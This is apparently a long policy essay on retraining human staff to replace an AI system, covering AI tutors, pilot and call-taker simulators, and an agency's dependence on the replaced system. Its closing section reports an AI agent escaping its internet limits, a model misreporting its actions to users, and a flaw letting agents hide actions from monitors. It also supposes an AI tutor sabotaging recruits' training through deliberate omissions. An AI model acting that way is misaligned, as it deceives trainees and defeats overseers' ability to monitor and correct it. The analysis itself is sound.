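People learn a skill partly by doing the parts of it that feel difficult, such as recalling a rule, noticing that an answer looks wrong and working out why. Psychologists call these "desirable difficulties", because practice that includes them often feels worse but produces learning that lasts longer. An assistant that does these parts for a learner improves her work but takes away her practice. It also weakens her reason to try, because, as Contractor and Reyes point out, once AI can write the essay, a student's own effort no longer makes it better.

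This explanation fits most of the results, but nobody has tested it directly. Researchers can randomly assign people a tool, but not how much thinking they do with it. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) note in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* that the developers in Shen and Tamkin's trial who asked conceptual questions, or adapted the AI's suggestions by hand, kept their skills, while those who handed over the task did not. But the developers who asked conceptual questions may have been more capable to begin with.

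The same model can help in either way. Suppose a recruit is practising on the claim from the bookkeeper who had one large payment in March. She gives the file to an ordinary chatbot, which tells her to approve the claim and drafts the letter. The decision is right, but when she meets the driver who earned nothing until October, she won't know why his claim is different.

A tutor would ask for her decision and her reason before offering any help. If she averaged the year and approved the claim, it would ask what the March payment was for and how she could find out. Once she had tried to answer, it would explain the rule about arrears. It would then give her a claim in which the employer paid the arrears in three instalments, and she would decide it with the tutor switched off.

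Limiting the tutor to hints has the best support because Bastani and colleagues compared it with an ordinary chatbot in a randomised trial. Asking students to attempt a problem first is also common in the tools that worked. Most teachers in the university trial chose to make students try a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer, and the Digital Tutor rarely gave answers.

But a tutor can also give too little help. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) with 329 students, in which those who received only reflective questions revised their work much less often than those whom the AI told what to change. Combining the two worked best. The trial measured how often students revised, not what they could later do alone. The tutors who cut short LearnLM's questioning had noticed the same problem. A recruit who is still stuck after two tries should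 probably see the worked solution and then work on a new claim of the same kind.

Making help slightly inconvenient may also discourage people from asking too soon. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, raising the deduction for a hint from 0.1 to 0.18 points roughly halved the number of requests, though the difference was only weakly significant. An agency could similarly require recruits to write down a decision before the tutor responds.

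A recruit could still ask another chatbot at home. Fan describes data from a learning platform on which, after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the problems that AI could solve. Their scores then rose in unsupervised tests and fell in supervised ones. An agency that tested its recruits online and unsupervised could therefore see their scores rise while their skills declined. It would need to hold regular unaided tests in a supervised room, and should use only those tests to decide when recruits move on to real claims.

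### From exam preparation to job training

StudentBench shows that a language model can teach people something in an hour that they can then do without it. An agency would need recruits to learn for months and remember for years, and the GRE result is weak evidence about either. Later hours of tutoring are likely to add less than the first, because a tutor will usually start with the mistakes that are easiest to correct. StudentBench also tested people immediately after the tutoring. In the Middlebury experiment, the AI group's lead in test scores shrank from 7.2 percentage points to 3.9 within a week. Fan mentions one longer follow-up, by Barcaui (2025), in which people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 points lower than the others in a surprise test 45 days later. There seems to be no comparably long follow-up of people who learned from a well-designed tutor.

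The test material also differs from some of what a rater has to learn. GRE questions have a single right answer, and the second test matched the first question by question in topic, format and difficulty. Parts of a rater's training are similar, including medical terms, effective dates and the conditions in the regulations. AI tutors would probably teach those parts well, and quick gains there could shorten the classroom stage. They can teach much less about when to distrust a medical report or whom to phone about a missing file, unless somebody has already put that knowledge into the practice cases.

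Experiments with adult workers have given mixed results, and most of them tested AI that helps people do a job rather than AI that teaches them to do it. Contractor and Reyes cite evidence that customer-support agents learned something from working with AI, and a study in which adults with less education kept some of their gains on a later task without it. They also describe a trial by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps senior lawyers can tell what is good about a draft and learn from it, while juniors can only accept it. If the pattern is general, such tools would help a rebuild less, because nearly everyone in the new workforce would be junior.

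The most encouraging result comes from a trial in which participants did all the work themselves. Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 people practise responding with empathy while an AI assessed their attempts and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations, according to Fan. Benefits officers and call-takers need this skill, and the result suggests that an AI's comments on recruits' own attempts may help them more than its explanations.

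No published trial appears to have taught public employees their job with a language-model tutor and then measured how well they did it without AI. The closest is *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (2026), which describes a city emergency agency that has used AI over a sustained period to train its call-takers, but leaves the effect on certification and live calls to future studies. *LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026) presents a system for adult workplace learning that controls when learners can use AI. This is the right idea, but its developer has tested only the software, with invented learners.

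A government could run the missing trial while it still had experienced staff to mark the results. The VA, for example, could take 350 new claims examiners, well within its normal yearly intake, and randomly assign half to an AI tutor and half to the usual course for the same number of hours. A trial of that size would have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. All the recruits would decide the same past claims without AI at the end of training and again six months later, and experienced raters would mark the decisions without knowing which recruits had used the tutor.

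## Simulators and how much practice in them carries over to real work

A recruit who has learned the rules still needs practice in applying them. A simulator imitates the work, its equipment or the people she will deal with, so she can practise without harming anyone. It can run at any hour and show her a rare case on her first day. This could matter a great deal to a rebuild, because supervised places on the job limit how many people an agency can qualify each year. But simulators ease that limit only if practice in them reduces the supervised work a recruit needs.

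### Measuring transfer

Aviation researchers measure this with the transfer effectiveness ratio, which is the number of real hours saved divided by the number of simulator hours spent:

(real hours needed without the simulator − real hours needed after it) ÷ simulator hours

Suppose trainees need 50 hours of real work to reach the standard, but similar trainees who first spend 30 hours in a simulator need only 35 hours of real work. The ratio is (50 − 35) / 30 = 0.5, so each simulator hour replaces half an hour of real work on average.

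The simulator group practised for longer in total, 65 hours instead of 50, as happens whenever the ratio is below 1. The simulator still helps the agency, even though these trainees didn't learn faster per hour, because simulator hours are easier to come by than supervised ones. If a trainee gets five supervised hours a week, she occupies a training place for seven weeks instead of ten, so the same number of places can train 43% more people.

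Each further simulator hour usually saves less real training time than the one before. In the example, the first ten hours might save 8 real hours, the next ten 5, and the last ten only 2. In the early hours, trainees learn what the simulator imitates well, such as the order of a checklist or where to look for a record. After that, most of what a trainee still lacks is what the simulator imitates badly, which more time in it won't teach her. She also needs some real hours however good the simulator is, because an examiner has to watch her do the job. An agency that knew only the average of 0.5 real hours saved per simulator hour might buy ten more hours per trainee, hoping to save five, and save less than two.

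Those ten hours could still be worth buying. If a supervised hour costs ten times as much as a simulator hour, each simulator hour covers its cost as long as it saves at least a tenth of a supervised hour. A cheap, crude simulator can therefore be a better purchase than an excellent one that trainees rarely get to use.

To calculate the ratio properly, an agency needs two comparable groups, the same standard for both, and a count of every simulator hour. The best-known recent attempt to replace real practice with simulation did not fully meet any of these requirements.

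### Pilot Training Next

In 2018 the US Air Force, which was short of pilots, began Pilot Training Next, an experimental course in Austin, Texas. The course aimed to cut basic pilot training from 12 months to six. *Pilot Training Next* (Lewis and Livingston, 2018) describes the first class of 20 students and 13 instructors.

Student pilots traditionally rehearsed by "chair flying", or sitting in a chair and imagining the flight. Some held a broomstick or a toilet plunger as the control stick, according to AviationPros' *The Air Force Is Producing New Pilots Much Faster*. They also used high-quality simulators, but had limited time in them because of the cost. In Austin, each student had his own virtual reality station in the classroom and shared another with his roommate at home. A station cost less than $15,000. Software called a synthetic tutor monitored his simulated flights and corrected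 his basic manoeuvres when no instructor was free, so that he didn't keep practising a mistake.

Experts thought the simulated aircraft flew realistically, but nobody had formally validated this. The designers left out motion because it would have made the stations harder to buy and repair. They thought students would probably gain more from constant access than from realism.

| | Usual course | Pilot Training Next, first class |
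|---|---|---|
| Length | About 12 months | 24 weeks |
| Hours in the T-6 training aircraft | 117 | 65, or 70 to 80 |
| First solo flight | 13th or 14th flight | 7th or 8th flight |
| Students who didn't finish | 7% | 35% |

The two figures for T-6 hours come from different accounts. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of Pilot Training Next* (Pope, 2019) gives an average of 65 hours, calculated from the students' grade books. *Pilot Training Next cadre discuss lessons learned, way forward* (Hawkins) gives 70 to 80 hours, along with 80 to 90 hours of formal simulator training.

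These numbers allow a rough estimate of the transfer effectiveness ratio. With Pope's hours, the students saved 52 real hours for about 85 in the simulator, a ratio of 0.61. With Hawkins' hours, the ratio is about 0.49. But neither estimate counts what students did at home. If that averaged another 100 hours (an invented figure), the first ratio would fall to 0.28. Both estimates also err in the other direction, because they count all the simulator hours. Students on the usual course had some simulator time too, so only the additional hours should count.

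A larger problem is that nobody showed that the two groups reached the same standard. Pope tried to compare the groups' scores on test flights but could not get the data. He relied instead on interviews with the programme's instructors, who agreed that the graduates were at least as good as many of their earlier students. The instructors may well have been right, but they were not independent judges because they had helped build the course.

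The early solo flights are more persuasive because a student can't fly alone until an instructor trusts them to. The instructors credited the simulators for these early solos. Heather Wilson, then Secretary of the Air Force, said that trainees usually fly about 10 minutes of a 90-minute first lesson, while those with a lot of virtual practice flew about 90% of it. The selection of students may explain part of this. One student in a later class had already flown 40 hours as a civilian and 1,500 as a drone pilot, and two who had learned to fly gliders went solo on their fourth and fifth flights.

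Lewis and Livingston say that none of the early findings would be statistically significant with so small a class, and that students did not need fewer hours of practice. Instead, students could start on the first day and fly the simulator as often as they liked. The course therefore saved calendar time and aircraft time, as expected with a ratio below 1.

The number of students who failed also reduces the gain in capacity. Pope calculates that the Air Force could train 44% more pilots with the same T-6 hours, but this appears to be a mistake. The course cut the hours per student by 44%, from 117 to 65, so the same hours would train 80% more. But only 65% of the first class finished, compared with 93% on the usual course. If the students who failed used as many hours as those who passed, the number of graduates would rise by only 26%. Most of them probably left earlier, so the true increase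 would be between 26% and 80%.

The experiment also had 13 instructors for 20 students, enough to give everyone a lot of attention. An agency short of experienced staff may struggle to match that ratio. The simulators let an instructor coach two students at once, and the synthetic tutor took over some of the repetitive checking, but Lewis and Livingston report that instructors' contact time did not fall at first. They expected one instructor to manage four students in the next class.

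### From 20 students to 1,500 pilots a year

By November 2022, the Air Force had built much of the experiment into its regular course at all three bases for novice pilots. It kept the 220 virtual reality stations, the software that corrects students' mistakes, and the rule that students can move ahead when they have mastered a stage. It dropped the simulators in students' homes.

AviationPros reports that the new course took about seven and a half months, compared with roughly 50 weeks before. Simulators may not explain the reduction, because the Air Force also began awarding students their wings earlier, after the T-6 stage and before advanced training in a second aircraft. Major General Clark Quinn said that students had previously waited another four to six months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Undergraduate Pilot Training 2.5 Is Now Just UPT After Being Fully Implemented*.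 Taking four to six months off 50 weeks leaves about five and a half to seven and a half months, so the earlier award of wings could account for the entire reduction. Quinn defended the change on the grounds that only 1% to 2% of students failed after the T-6 stage. That is a good reason to award wings sooner, but doing so doesn't get pilots to a working squadron any faster.

The regular course also did not cut real flying as the experiment had. Critics had feared that it would, but Quinn and other officials said they had added flying hours as well as simulator hours. At full scale, the simulators mostly replaced practice in a chair with a broomstick.

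It is still unclear whether the graduates are as good as earlier ones. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Riley, who had overseen the later experimental classes, told the San Antonio Express-News that their graduates performed "statistically indistinguishable from their counterparts". But only 42 students had graduated from the experiment by 2019, and a comparison that small can miss a sizeable difference. Differences in grading methods and software also made the comparison harder. Some experienced instructors worried that new pilots would have weaker hand-flying skills. Quinn said in 2023 that a full assessment would take about five years, because the Air Force had to follow graduates into their operational units and ask how they were doing.

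The Air Force still could not produce the 1,500 pilots a year it wanted. Air Education and Training Command's *Boosting readiness* (2025) quotes Brigadier General Matthew Leard, who was in charge of the command's plans, as saying that "our fundamental challenge was getting enough flying hours in the T-6A". Because of maintenance problems, one base, Columbus, had 25% to 30% fewer useful student flights than two others. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Undergraduate Pilot Training Program Targets 1,500 Pilots Annually* (2025) reports that fewer than 65% of the trainer aircraft were fit to fly in fiscal 2024, against a target of 70%, and that a new jet trainer, the T-7, was years late.

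The Air Force responded by buying real flight time from civilian schools, where students now begin by flying light aircraft for 110 to 120 hours over up to 139 days. They then spend 108 days at a military base, with 55 hours in the T-6 and 50 in a simulator. This gives them 165 to 175 hours of real flying, compared with about 127 in the previous course. (The magazine's own total is nearly 200, more than the parts add up to.) One school's contract is worth $835 million over ten years, according to Airforce Technology's *USAF awards $835m Initial Pilot Training contract to US Aviation Academy*.

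The new arrangement appears to have worked, at least in the number of pilots graduating. In September 2026 the Air Force was on track to graduate 1,500 pilots for the fiscal year (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force on track to graduate 1,500 new pilots this fiscal year*). It did this without adding another training wing, according to AVweb's *Air Force On Track To Graduate 1,500 Pilots Under New Training Model*.

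According to the Air Force, then, the main shortage was of flying hours in one type of aircraft, though instructors were scarce too. Quinn, by then head of the training command, said in 2026 that the new model was built to overcome both shortages. But too few civilians wanted to teach on the simulators at Columbus and Laughlin, two of the training bases, so military pilots had to fill in. An agency that buys simulators that need an instructor present may only replace its existing bottleneck with a shortage of simulator instructors.

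Students still spend nearly half of their hours in the military stage in a simulator. That stage takes 31% fewer training days than before, although the civilian flying and a redesigned syllabus probably explain much of the reduction. The Air Force seems to have decided that simulators could prepare students for real flying and make better use of their flight time, but that students should still fly more than the T-6 fleet would allow.

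It could buy the rest because civilian schools teach people to fly. Some rebuilding agencies could do something similar. Recruits who will rate disability claims might spend six months assessing claims at an insurer, where they would learn to read medical evidence and question employers on real cases. They wouldn't learn the agency's own rules there, just as pilots don't learn military flying in light aircraft, but the agency could keep its few supervised places for what only it can teach. Agencies can't do this for work that exists nowhere else, such as running a country's only air traffic service.

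### Control-tower simulators

Air traffic controllers already use simulators that show the view from a particular airport's tower. They can practise runway crossings, radio phrases and difficult traffic before they direct real aircraft. The FAA (2025) credits the simulators with cutting training time by 27%, citing a 2021 study of new hires. The estimated saving is about $55,000 per new hire. Controllers who had already qualified at another facility finished 21% quicker.

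The figure for qualified controllers is perhaps more informative, because they mainly had to learn the new airport. A rebuilding agency could expect something similar from a simulator of its own forms, databases and offices, and less from a generic one.

The 27% figure needs some caution because it comes from the FAA, which is still buying the equipment, and the announcement doesn't explain how the study chose its comparison group. If towers with simulators were also better staffed or had simpler traffic, their trainees might have finished sooner anyway. The figure also measures elapsed time, so it gives no ratio of real hours to simulator hours. *Evaluation of an Out-of-the-Window Air Traffic Control Tower Simulation for Controller Training*, an older trial, also found that training with a simulator was faster than traditional training, which makes some real benefit more likely. The Philippine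 aviation authority plans to shorten its training from nine months to six, but this is only a forecast.

Access limits the benefit for now. The FAA has 111 of these simulators for 264 towers, and controllers at 173 towers have none on site, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA seeks industry feedback on tower simulation system enhancement program*. Those controllers must travel to use one, which takes them away from towers that may already be short-staffed. The agency plans to install 86 more simulators. Pilot Training Next's designers accepted a cruder simulator so that every student could have one.

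### Simulated callers and clients

Much public work consists of talking to people. Trainees used to rehearse these conversations with an actor or a colleague, but a language model can now play the other person. The developer gives the model a character, a mood and a set of facts, some of which it should reveal only if the trainee asks. Afterwards a model compares the transcript with what a good officer would have done and comments on the trainee's performance.

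For the bookkeeper's disability claim, the model might play her employer and mention the arrears only if the trainee asked what the March payment was for. If the trainee asked only for the amount, the model would leave out the arrears, and the feedback would later point out the missed question. With a paper file, a person has to withhold the employer's answer until the trainee asks for it, while the model can do this for every recruit at once.

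The model may also be too easy to talk to. Developers train commercial chatbots to be patient and helpful, while a real employer may be rude, misremember the dates or hang up. If the simulated employer volunteers the arrears whenever the trainee hesitates, she'll learn that hesitating works. Somebody who has made these calls needs to try the simulator before trainees use it.

The clearest evidence on feedback comes from counselling. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise with a simulated client, with or without AI feedback. The feedback suggested better replies and gave reasons for them. Counsellors who received it improved by 0.32 to 0.39 standard deviations in asking questions and reflecting back what the client had said. Those who only practised did not improve in these skills,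 and their empathy fell by 0.52 standard deviations.

Practice can make people worse because it strengthens whatever they do, including their bad habits. The counsellors without feedback went on trying to solve the client's problem, while those with it said they had learned to listen and to acknowledge feelings. The empathy trial by Kumar and colleagues, in which people also received AI comments on their own attempts, fits this explanation. But both groups in the counselling trial used the simulator, so the trial shows the value of feedback, not whether simulated clients are better than other training. It also measured the counsellors' skills only with simulated clients, so it doesn't show whether real clients would notice a difference.

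Feedback can also cause problems. In *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies in Simulation Training* (2023), Fazlollahi and colleagues studied medical students learning to remove a simulated brain tumour. An AI tutor measured a few aspects of their technique and coached them towards an expert's level. The students operated more safely, but moved more slowly and worked less efficiently than students without the tutor. The researchers found these unintended effects because they also looked at measures that the tutor was not teaching.

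The same problem could easily arise in emergency call-taking. If a simulator scores call-takers on whether they ask every question in the protocol, they will probably learn to ask them all, even when the caller has already said that the house is on fire. Trainers should therefore also measure some things that the feedback never mentions, such as the time it takes to send an ambulance, and check whether any get worse.

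An emergency agency that trains call-takers with AI could easily measure how much the practice carries over to live calls. It could randomly assign half of its recruits to 40 hours with simulated callers, then count the supervised hours on live calls that each group needs before a supervisor signs them off. If recruits usually need 200 hours and the simulator group needs 180, then 40 simulator hours have saved 20 supervised hours, a ratio of 0.5. Supervisors should not know who used the simulator, or they might sign those recruits off early because they expect them to do well.

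### When the practice cases come from the incumbent system

A simulator for office work needs cases, and a rebuilding agency's largest supply will be the incumbent system's records. Recruits who train on these records can come to expect the wrong mix of work, even if the records are accurate.

Rare cases are the simplest problem. Suppose one claim in 200 involves arrears like the bookkeeper's. A recruit who practises on 400 claims drawn at random will see about two of them, and may learn nothing from either. If the designers raised the share to one in ten, she would see 40, but she might then suspect arrears in ordinary claims and phone employers who have nothing to add. She would do better to practise on many rare cases first and then on claims in their real proportions, so that she learns both how to handle an unusual claim and how rarely to expect one.

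The system's own mistakes are harder to see. Suppose arrears occur in 2% of claims, but the system recognises only half of them and refuses the rest as ordinary high earnings. A simulator built from its records would label only 1% of claims as arrears. In 1,000 practice claims, a recruit would meet ten in which approval counts as the right answer and ten very similar ones in which it counts as wrong. She would learn either to guess or to tell them apart by some irrelevant detail. If a language model wrote new cases from the same records, it would copy this pattern, and it might also make the claims more typical than real ones.

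Some work never reaches the records. There may be no recorded decision for people who gave up halfway through an application, or who phoned, got a wrong answer and never applied. The claims that were recorded may also be more complete than those recruits will receive, because a system that can fetch bank and hospital records in seconds will produce complete files. Once it is switched off, the same claims will arrive incomplete, and a recruit who has practised only on complete files won't have learned to notice missing pages.

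Claimants also adapt to whoever is deciding their claims. If they have learned which phrases the system responds to, their applications will contain those phrases. Once officers start reading the applications, claimants may change them again in ways that no archive can show.

The agency can check the mix against evidence that the system did not produce. It could use claims from before the system arrived, files from appeals, and a random sample of recent claims that people investigate from the beginning, including by phoning employers. Each has its own bias. Old claims predate changes in the rules, for instance, and appeals overrepresent refusals. The random sample is the most useful because it shows how common each kind of claim is now, but it takes experienced investigators to produce. (The hard faults used to test the Navy's Digital Tutor would likewise have been a poor guide to an ordinary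 week at sea.)

### Who checks the simulator

Aviation has the most developed system for checking simulators. GAO's *Flight Simulators* (2026) describes the FAA's National Simulator Program, which does this work. Before an airline can use a new simulator in approved training, a team of inspectors and engineers usually spends three days testing whether it handles like the real aircraft in the air and on the ground. The results go into a master test guide, and inspectors return for about a day every 12 to 36 months to compare the simulator's current behaviour with the guide. They also assess significant hardware or software changes. If the guide goes missing and the operator doesn't replace it within 30 days, the simulator automatically loses its approval.

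The programme is now stretched. It had 23 staff for 190 simulators in 1990, and 25 for 1,181 at the end of 2025. Only 14 of the 25 are inspectors, or one for every 84 simulators. The FAA has coped mainly by checking reliable simulators less often. One operator asked to go back to more frequent checks because it wanted more oversight, but officials told GAO they would not consider such requests. Another began doing more checks of its own.

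Simulator inspectors would need about 110 type ratings, which are licences to fly particular aircraft, to cover all the simulators they inspect, but together they hold about 35. The rules therefore require the operator to provide pilots who know the aircraft. Officials argue that an inspector's general ability to evaluate simulators matters more than experience with a particular model, which is plausible as long as someone at the inspection has flown the actual aircraft.

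A benefits agency could copy most of this. Its test guide would be a fixed set of real claims and recorded calls, with outcomes that people had decided independently of the incumbent system. Each time a developer changed the model behind the simulator, inspectors would rerun the set to check that simulated employers still withheld the information they should and that the feedback still favoured the right decisions. They would have to do this more often than every 12 months, because a supplier may update a language model several times a year.

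It is harder to check whether a simulated claimant is realistic than whether a simulated aircraft is. Engineers can measure how an aircraft responds to its controls, and that response stays the same from year to year. Claimants differ, and nobody can measure in the same way how a worried one responds to a question, so judging a simulated claimant takes people who have spoken to many real ones. An agency that lost all its experienced staff would have no equivalent of the pilot who knows the aircraft. It could borrow advocates or retired officers, but it would do better to settle the test guide while its own staff were still there.

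Standards for new technology also develop slowly. The FAA has approved two simulators that use virtual or mixed reality by granting exceptions to its rules, because it considers the technology too new for permanent standards. For aircraft that combine features of aeroplanes and helicopters, it has set aside ten years to gather data and develop standards with manufacturers. A government that needed AI-generated callers within months would have to use them before anyone had agreed on how to test them.

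Checking the simulator against the recruits' first real work could limit the risk. Student pilots in the Air Force experiment had a motto, "Sim to learn and fly to confirm". If recruits who score well in the simulator also do well on their first 50 supervised claims, the simulator is probably teaching something useful. If the scores are unrelated, or if recruits with good simulator scores tend to make a particular mistake on real claims, the designers know what to investigate. This check adds almost no work, because supervisors have to review those claims anyway, but it works only if supervisors reach their own decisions before they see the incumbent system's answer.

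## Depending on the replaced system for access, accuracy and honesty

An agency without experienced staff could have the incumbent system write the manual, tutor the recruits, play the claimants and mark the exams. It would then depend on that system in four ways:

1. for access, because training stops if nobody can use the system
2. for accuracy, because recruits learn its mistakes along with everything else
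3. for honesty, because it might mislead recruits in ways that ordinary mistakes would not
4. for judging readiness, because nobody else can tell when a recruit is good enough to work alone

How much each dependency matters depends on why the government wants people back. The table assumes the weakest position, in which every training tool runs on the incumbent system and the agency has kept no experienced people and no independent record of how to do the work. "Fatal" means that training can't continue or that nobody can rely on it. "Costly" means that training works but takes longer or teaches some mistakes.

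| Dependence | Change of policy | Outage or withdrawal | Loss of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Harmless | Fatal | Harmless, unless officials have to disconnect the system |
| Accuracy | Costly | Costly | Fatal if they doubt its decisions in this work |
| Honesty | Probably harmless | Probably harmless | Fatal if they suspect deception |
| Judging readiness | Costly | Fatal | Fatal |

### Losing access

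Leading AI models became unavailable for several unrelated reasons in 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended the model for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Customers got it back on 1 July. A course that relied on Fable 5 would have been without it for about 12 working days, which trainers could have filled with reading and paper exercises.

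The model behaved slightly differently after it came back. The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, and Anthropic responded with a stricter filter, which blocks harmless coding requests more often and passes them to an older model. Recruits learning to rate disability claims would hardly notice the change, but it might affect those learning to secure a government network, because the filters deliberately block ambiguous security questions.

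A second supplier might not have helped. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. But Anthropic suspended only its two newest models, so a tutor running on an older one would have kept working.

A government can also cut off its own agencies' access to an AI model. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on how the Pentagon could use its models. President Trump then told most agencies to stop using them immediately and gave the Pentagon six months, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. The State Department, the Treasury, and Health and Human Services soon stopped, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026). The Pentagon took much longer.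 Its analysts used Claude inside Maven, its main data platform, and experts said nobody could remove it overnight, according to EuroZprávy.cz's *Pentagon trucuje. Nedostal plný přístup k AI od Anthropicu, tak se pomstil*, a Czech article that draws on BBC reporting.

An agency with six months' notice could use that time to save cases and record how the system behaves, but one that had to stop using the system immediately could not. Either way, if the same company supplied the tutor and the system being replaced, the agency would lose both.

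A developer's safety pause is a limited threat to access. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past the limits on its internet access during training. The company then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. The pause seems to have covered OpenAI's own work, so an agency using a model already on sale would probably not have noticed. But OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), so an agency waiting for the next model would have been affected.

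Developers can also run short of computing capacity. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in September OpenAI paused new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT tier to keep capacity for existing subscribers. Government contracts work differently, but an agency that waited until an emergency to look for an AI tutor could still have to wait behind existing customers.

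The most likely interruption to a long training programme is probably the retirement of the AI model behind the tutor. OpenAI gave six months' notice that GPT-5 would stop working in other organisations' software on 11 December 2026, about 16 months after its release (TecAdmin, *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026*, 2026). Versions that customers had trained further stop on the same day, so an agency would also lose a tutor it had adapted. An en route air traffic controller takes at least 4.8 years on average to certify, which is longer than three such models in a row would last.

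Google handles some retirements by redirecting requests to a newer model. From 1 December 2026, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro go automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to TecAdmin's *Gemini 2.5 Pro & Flash Shutdown on 1 Dec 2026* (2026). A tutor built on the old model would keep answering instead of showing an error message, so the trainers might not realise that it now ran on a model they had never tested.

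An agency that is rebuilding as a matter of policy can plan around most of these events. An outage in the system being replaced also disables any tutor that runs on it the same day. Distrust of the system doesn't cut off access to the tutor unless it stems from a security breach that forces officials to disconnect the system.

### Learning the system's mistakes

A system can decide most claims correctly and still teach badly. Suppose it gets 6% of its decisions wrong, about the VA's present rate, and a recruit studies 500 of them, including 30 mistakes. If the mistakes are scattered at random, she will probably still learn the right rules, because each mistake contradicts many correct decisions. If all 30 concern employers who paid arrears, she may learn a wrong rule and apply it to every such claim. For teaching, whether the mistakes form a pattern matters more than the error rate. They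 probably will form one if a single model has decided every claim.

Recruits have some chance of catching a false statement, because it may contradict the regulations or another lesson, but an omission doesn't contradict anything. Suppose the tutor teaches recruits to average a claimant's earnings over the year, which works for most claims, and never mentions arrears. A recruit who gets the bookkeeper's file can follow the whole lesson and reach an answer. She would suspect that something was missing only if she knew that one large payment can matter, which the lesson left out. Practice questions won't help her if the same tutor wrote them. An appeal might, but only if she has wrongly refused a claim, because people don't appeal when they wrongly receive money.

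Error rates in AI teaching material vary with the subject and with who checks it. LearnLM's drafts for school maths pupils had about one factual error per 700 messages, while students in StudentBench disputed about 11% of one small model's maths answers. These disputes were some indication of quality, since Northcutt and colleagues found that tutors whose practice problems experts preferred also tended to receive fewer disputes in maths.

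Experts found omissions in about a quarter of a 2024 model's summaries of old program code, and a beginner would have been unlikely to notice them. In law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the best model it tested answered 90.5% of questions correctly. These tests are too different to compare closely, and a tutor that can look up the regulations should do better than one that relies only on its training.

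After a policy change, the agency has time to find the mistakes by editing old claims and running them through the system again. After an outage, it has only the saved lessons, so finding the same mistakes takes longer. If officials distrust the system because it decides these claims badly, its lessons are of little use until someone who knows the work has checked them.

### Misleading teaching

Checking a sample of the system's answers would prove much less if the system were dishonest, because it might answer correctly in tests and mislead recruits in lessons. An honest system with a faulty rule will usually apply it in both. The dishonest behaviour could arise in the system's training, or somebody with access could introduce it. The supplier would have a commercial motive to do so, since it would lose a contract if the recruits succeeded.

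*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A tutor with that ability could make recruits trust its lessons more than they should, or convince officials that people will never be ready to take over. But winning an argument or a donation is different from teaching thousands of recruits a false rule for months while they read the regulations and compare notes.

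Developers' own tests also show that models sometimes mislead users. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest with users about what it had done and did worse than its predecessor on tests of how well it followed people's wishes. The tests let OpenAI find the problem and hold the model back, but they also show that a newer model isn't necessarily more honest.

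Monitoring can have gaps too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

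There is no known case of an AI model sabotaging the training of people. Sabotage would be hard to recognise because the easiest method would be to leave something out, such as a rule, which would look like an ordinary omission. An agency can detect the gap without knowing whether it was deliberate by testing recruits, unaided, on cases the system has never seen. Their scores will be lower as long as the cases involve the missing rule. If the system also wrote the test, it could leave the rule out of that too.

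The risk is probably small while officials have good reason to trust the system. After an outage, it is limited to material the system wrote earlier. If officials suspect that the system is misleading them, they can't use it as a teacher, and they can't find out whether they are right by asking it.

### Deciding when a recruit is ready

Somebody also has to decide when a recruit can work alone. Without experienced staff, the easiest measure is how often her decisions match the incumbent system's. Suppose the system decides 90 of 100 test claims correctly. A recruit who has learned to copy it perfectly agrees with it on all 100 and gets 90 right. A second recruit gets 95 right, including 8 that the system got wrong. She agrees with the system on the 87 claims they both got right and at most 2 that they both got wrong, for a maximum of 89. If the pass mark were 90% agreement, she would fail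 even though she is more accurate than the first recruit, who would pass.

After a change of policy, marking recruits against the system they will replace is a tolerable way to begin. Recruits who match a system that everyone trusts will do about as well as the public is used to, and the agency can send disagreements between recruits and the system to an appeals board, if people still run the board. After an outage, the system can't mark anything, and without saved answers the agency may be unable to tell a competent recruit from one who is only confident. When officials distrust the system, a recruit's agreement with it is poor evidence of competence.

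Recruits can test whether a mail server they repaired works, but someone independent has to check whether their disability ratings are correct. Without that check, training could appear to go well for months even if recruits were getting ratings wrong.

### Using another AI system to teach

The best reply to the objection is that a government could use a tutor other than the system being replaced, such as another developer's model, an older version of the same system, or an open-weight model run on its own machines.

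A model from another developer would protect the training from an outage or a hidden distortion at the first company, but not from a government order covering both. Moving a tutor should be fairly easy, because much of it consists of written instructions and practice cases. Several US agencies replaced Claude with rivals' tools soon after the order to stop using it. A different model from the same developer might protect the agency less. In StudentBench, AI tutors from the same company had similar teaching habits, such as whether they asked students to explain their thinking, and no company's range of scores overlapped with another's.

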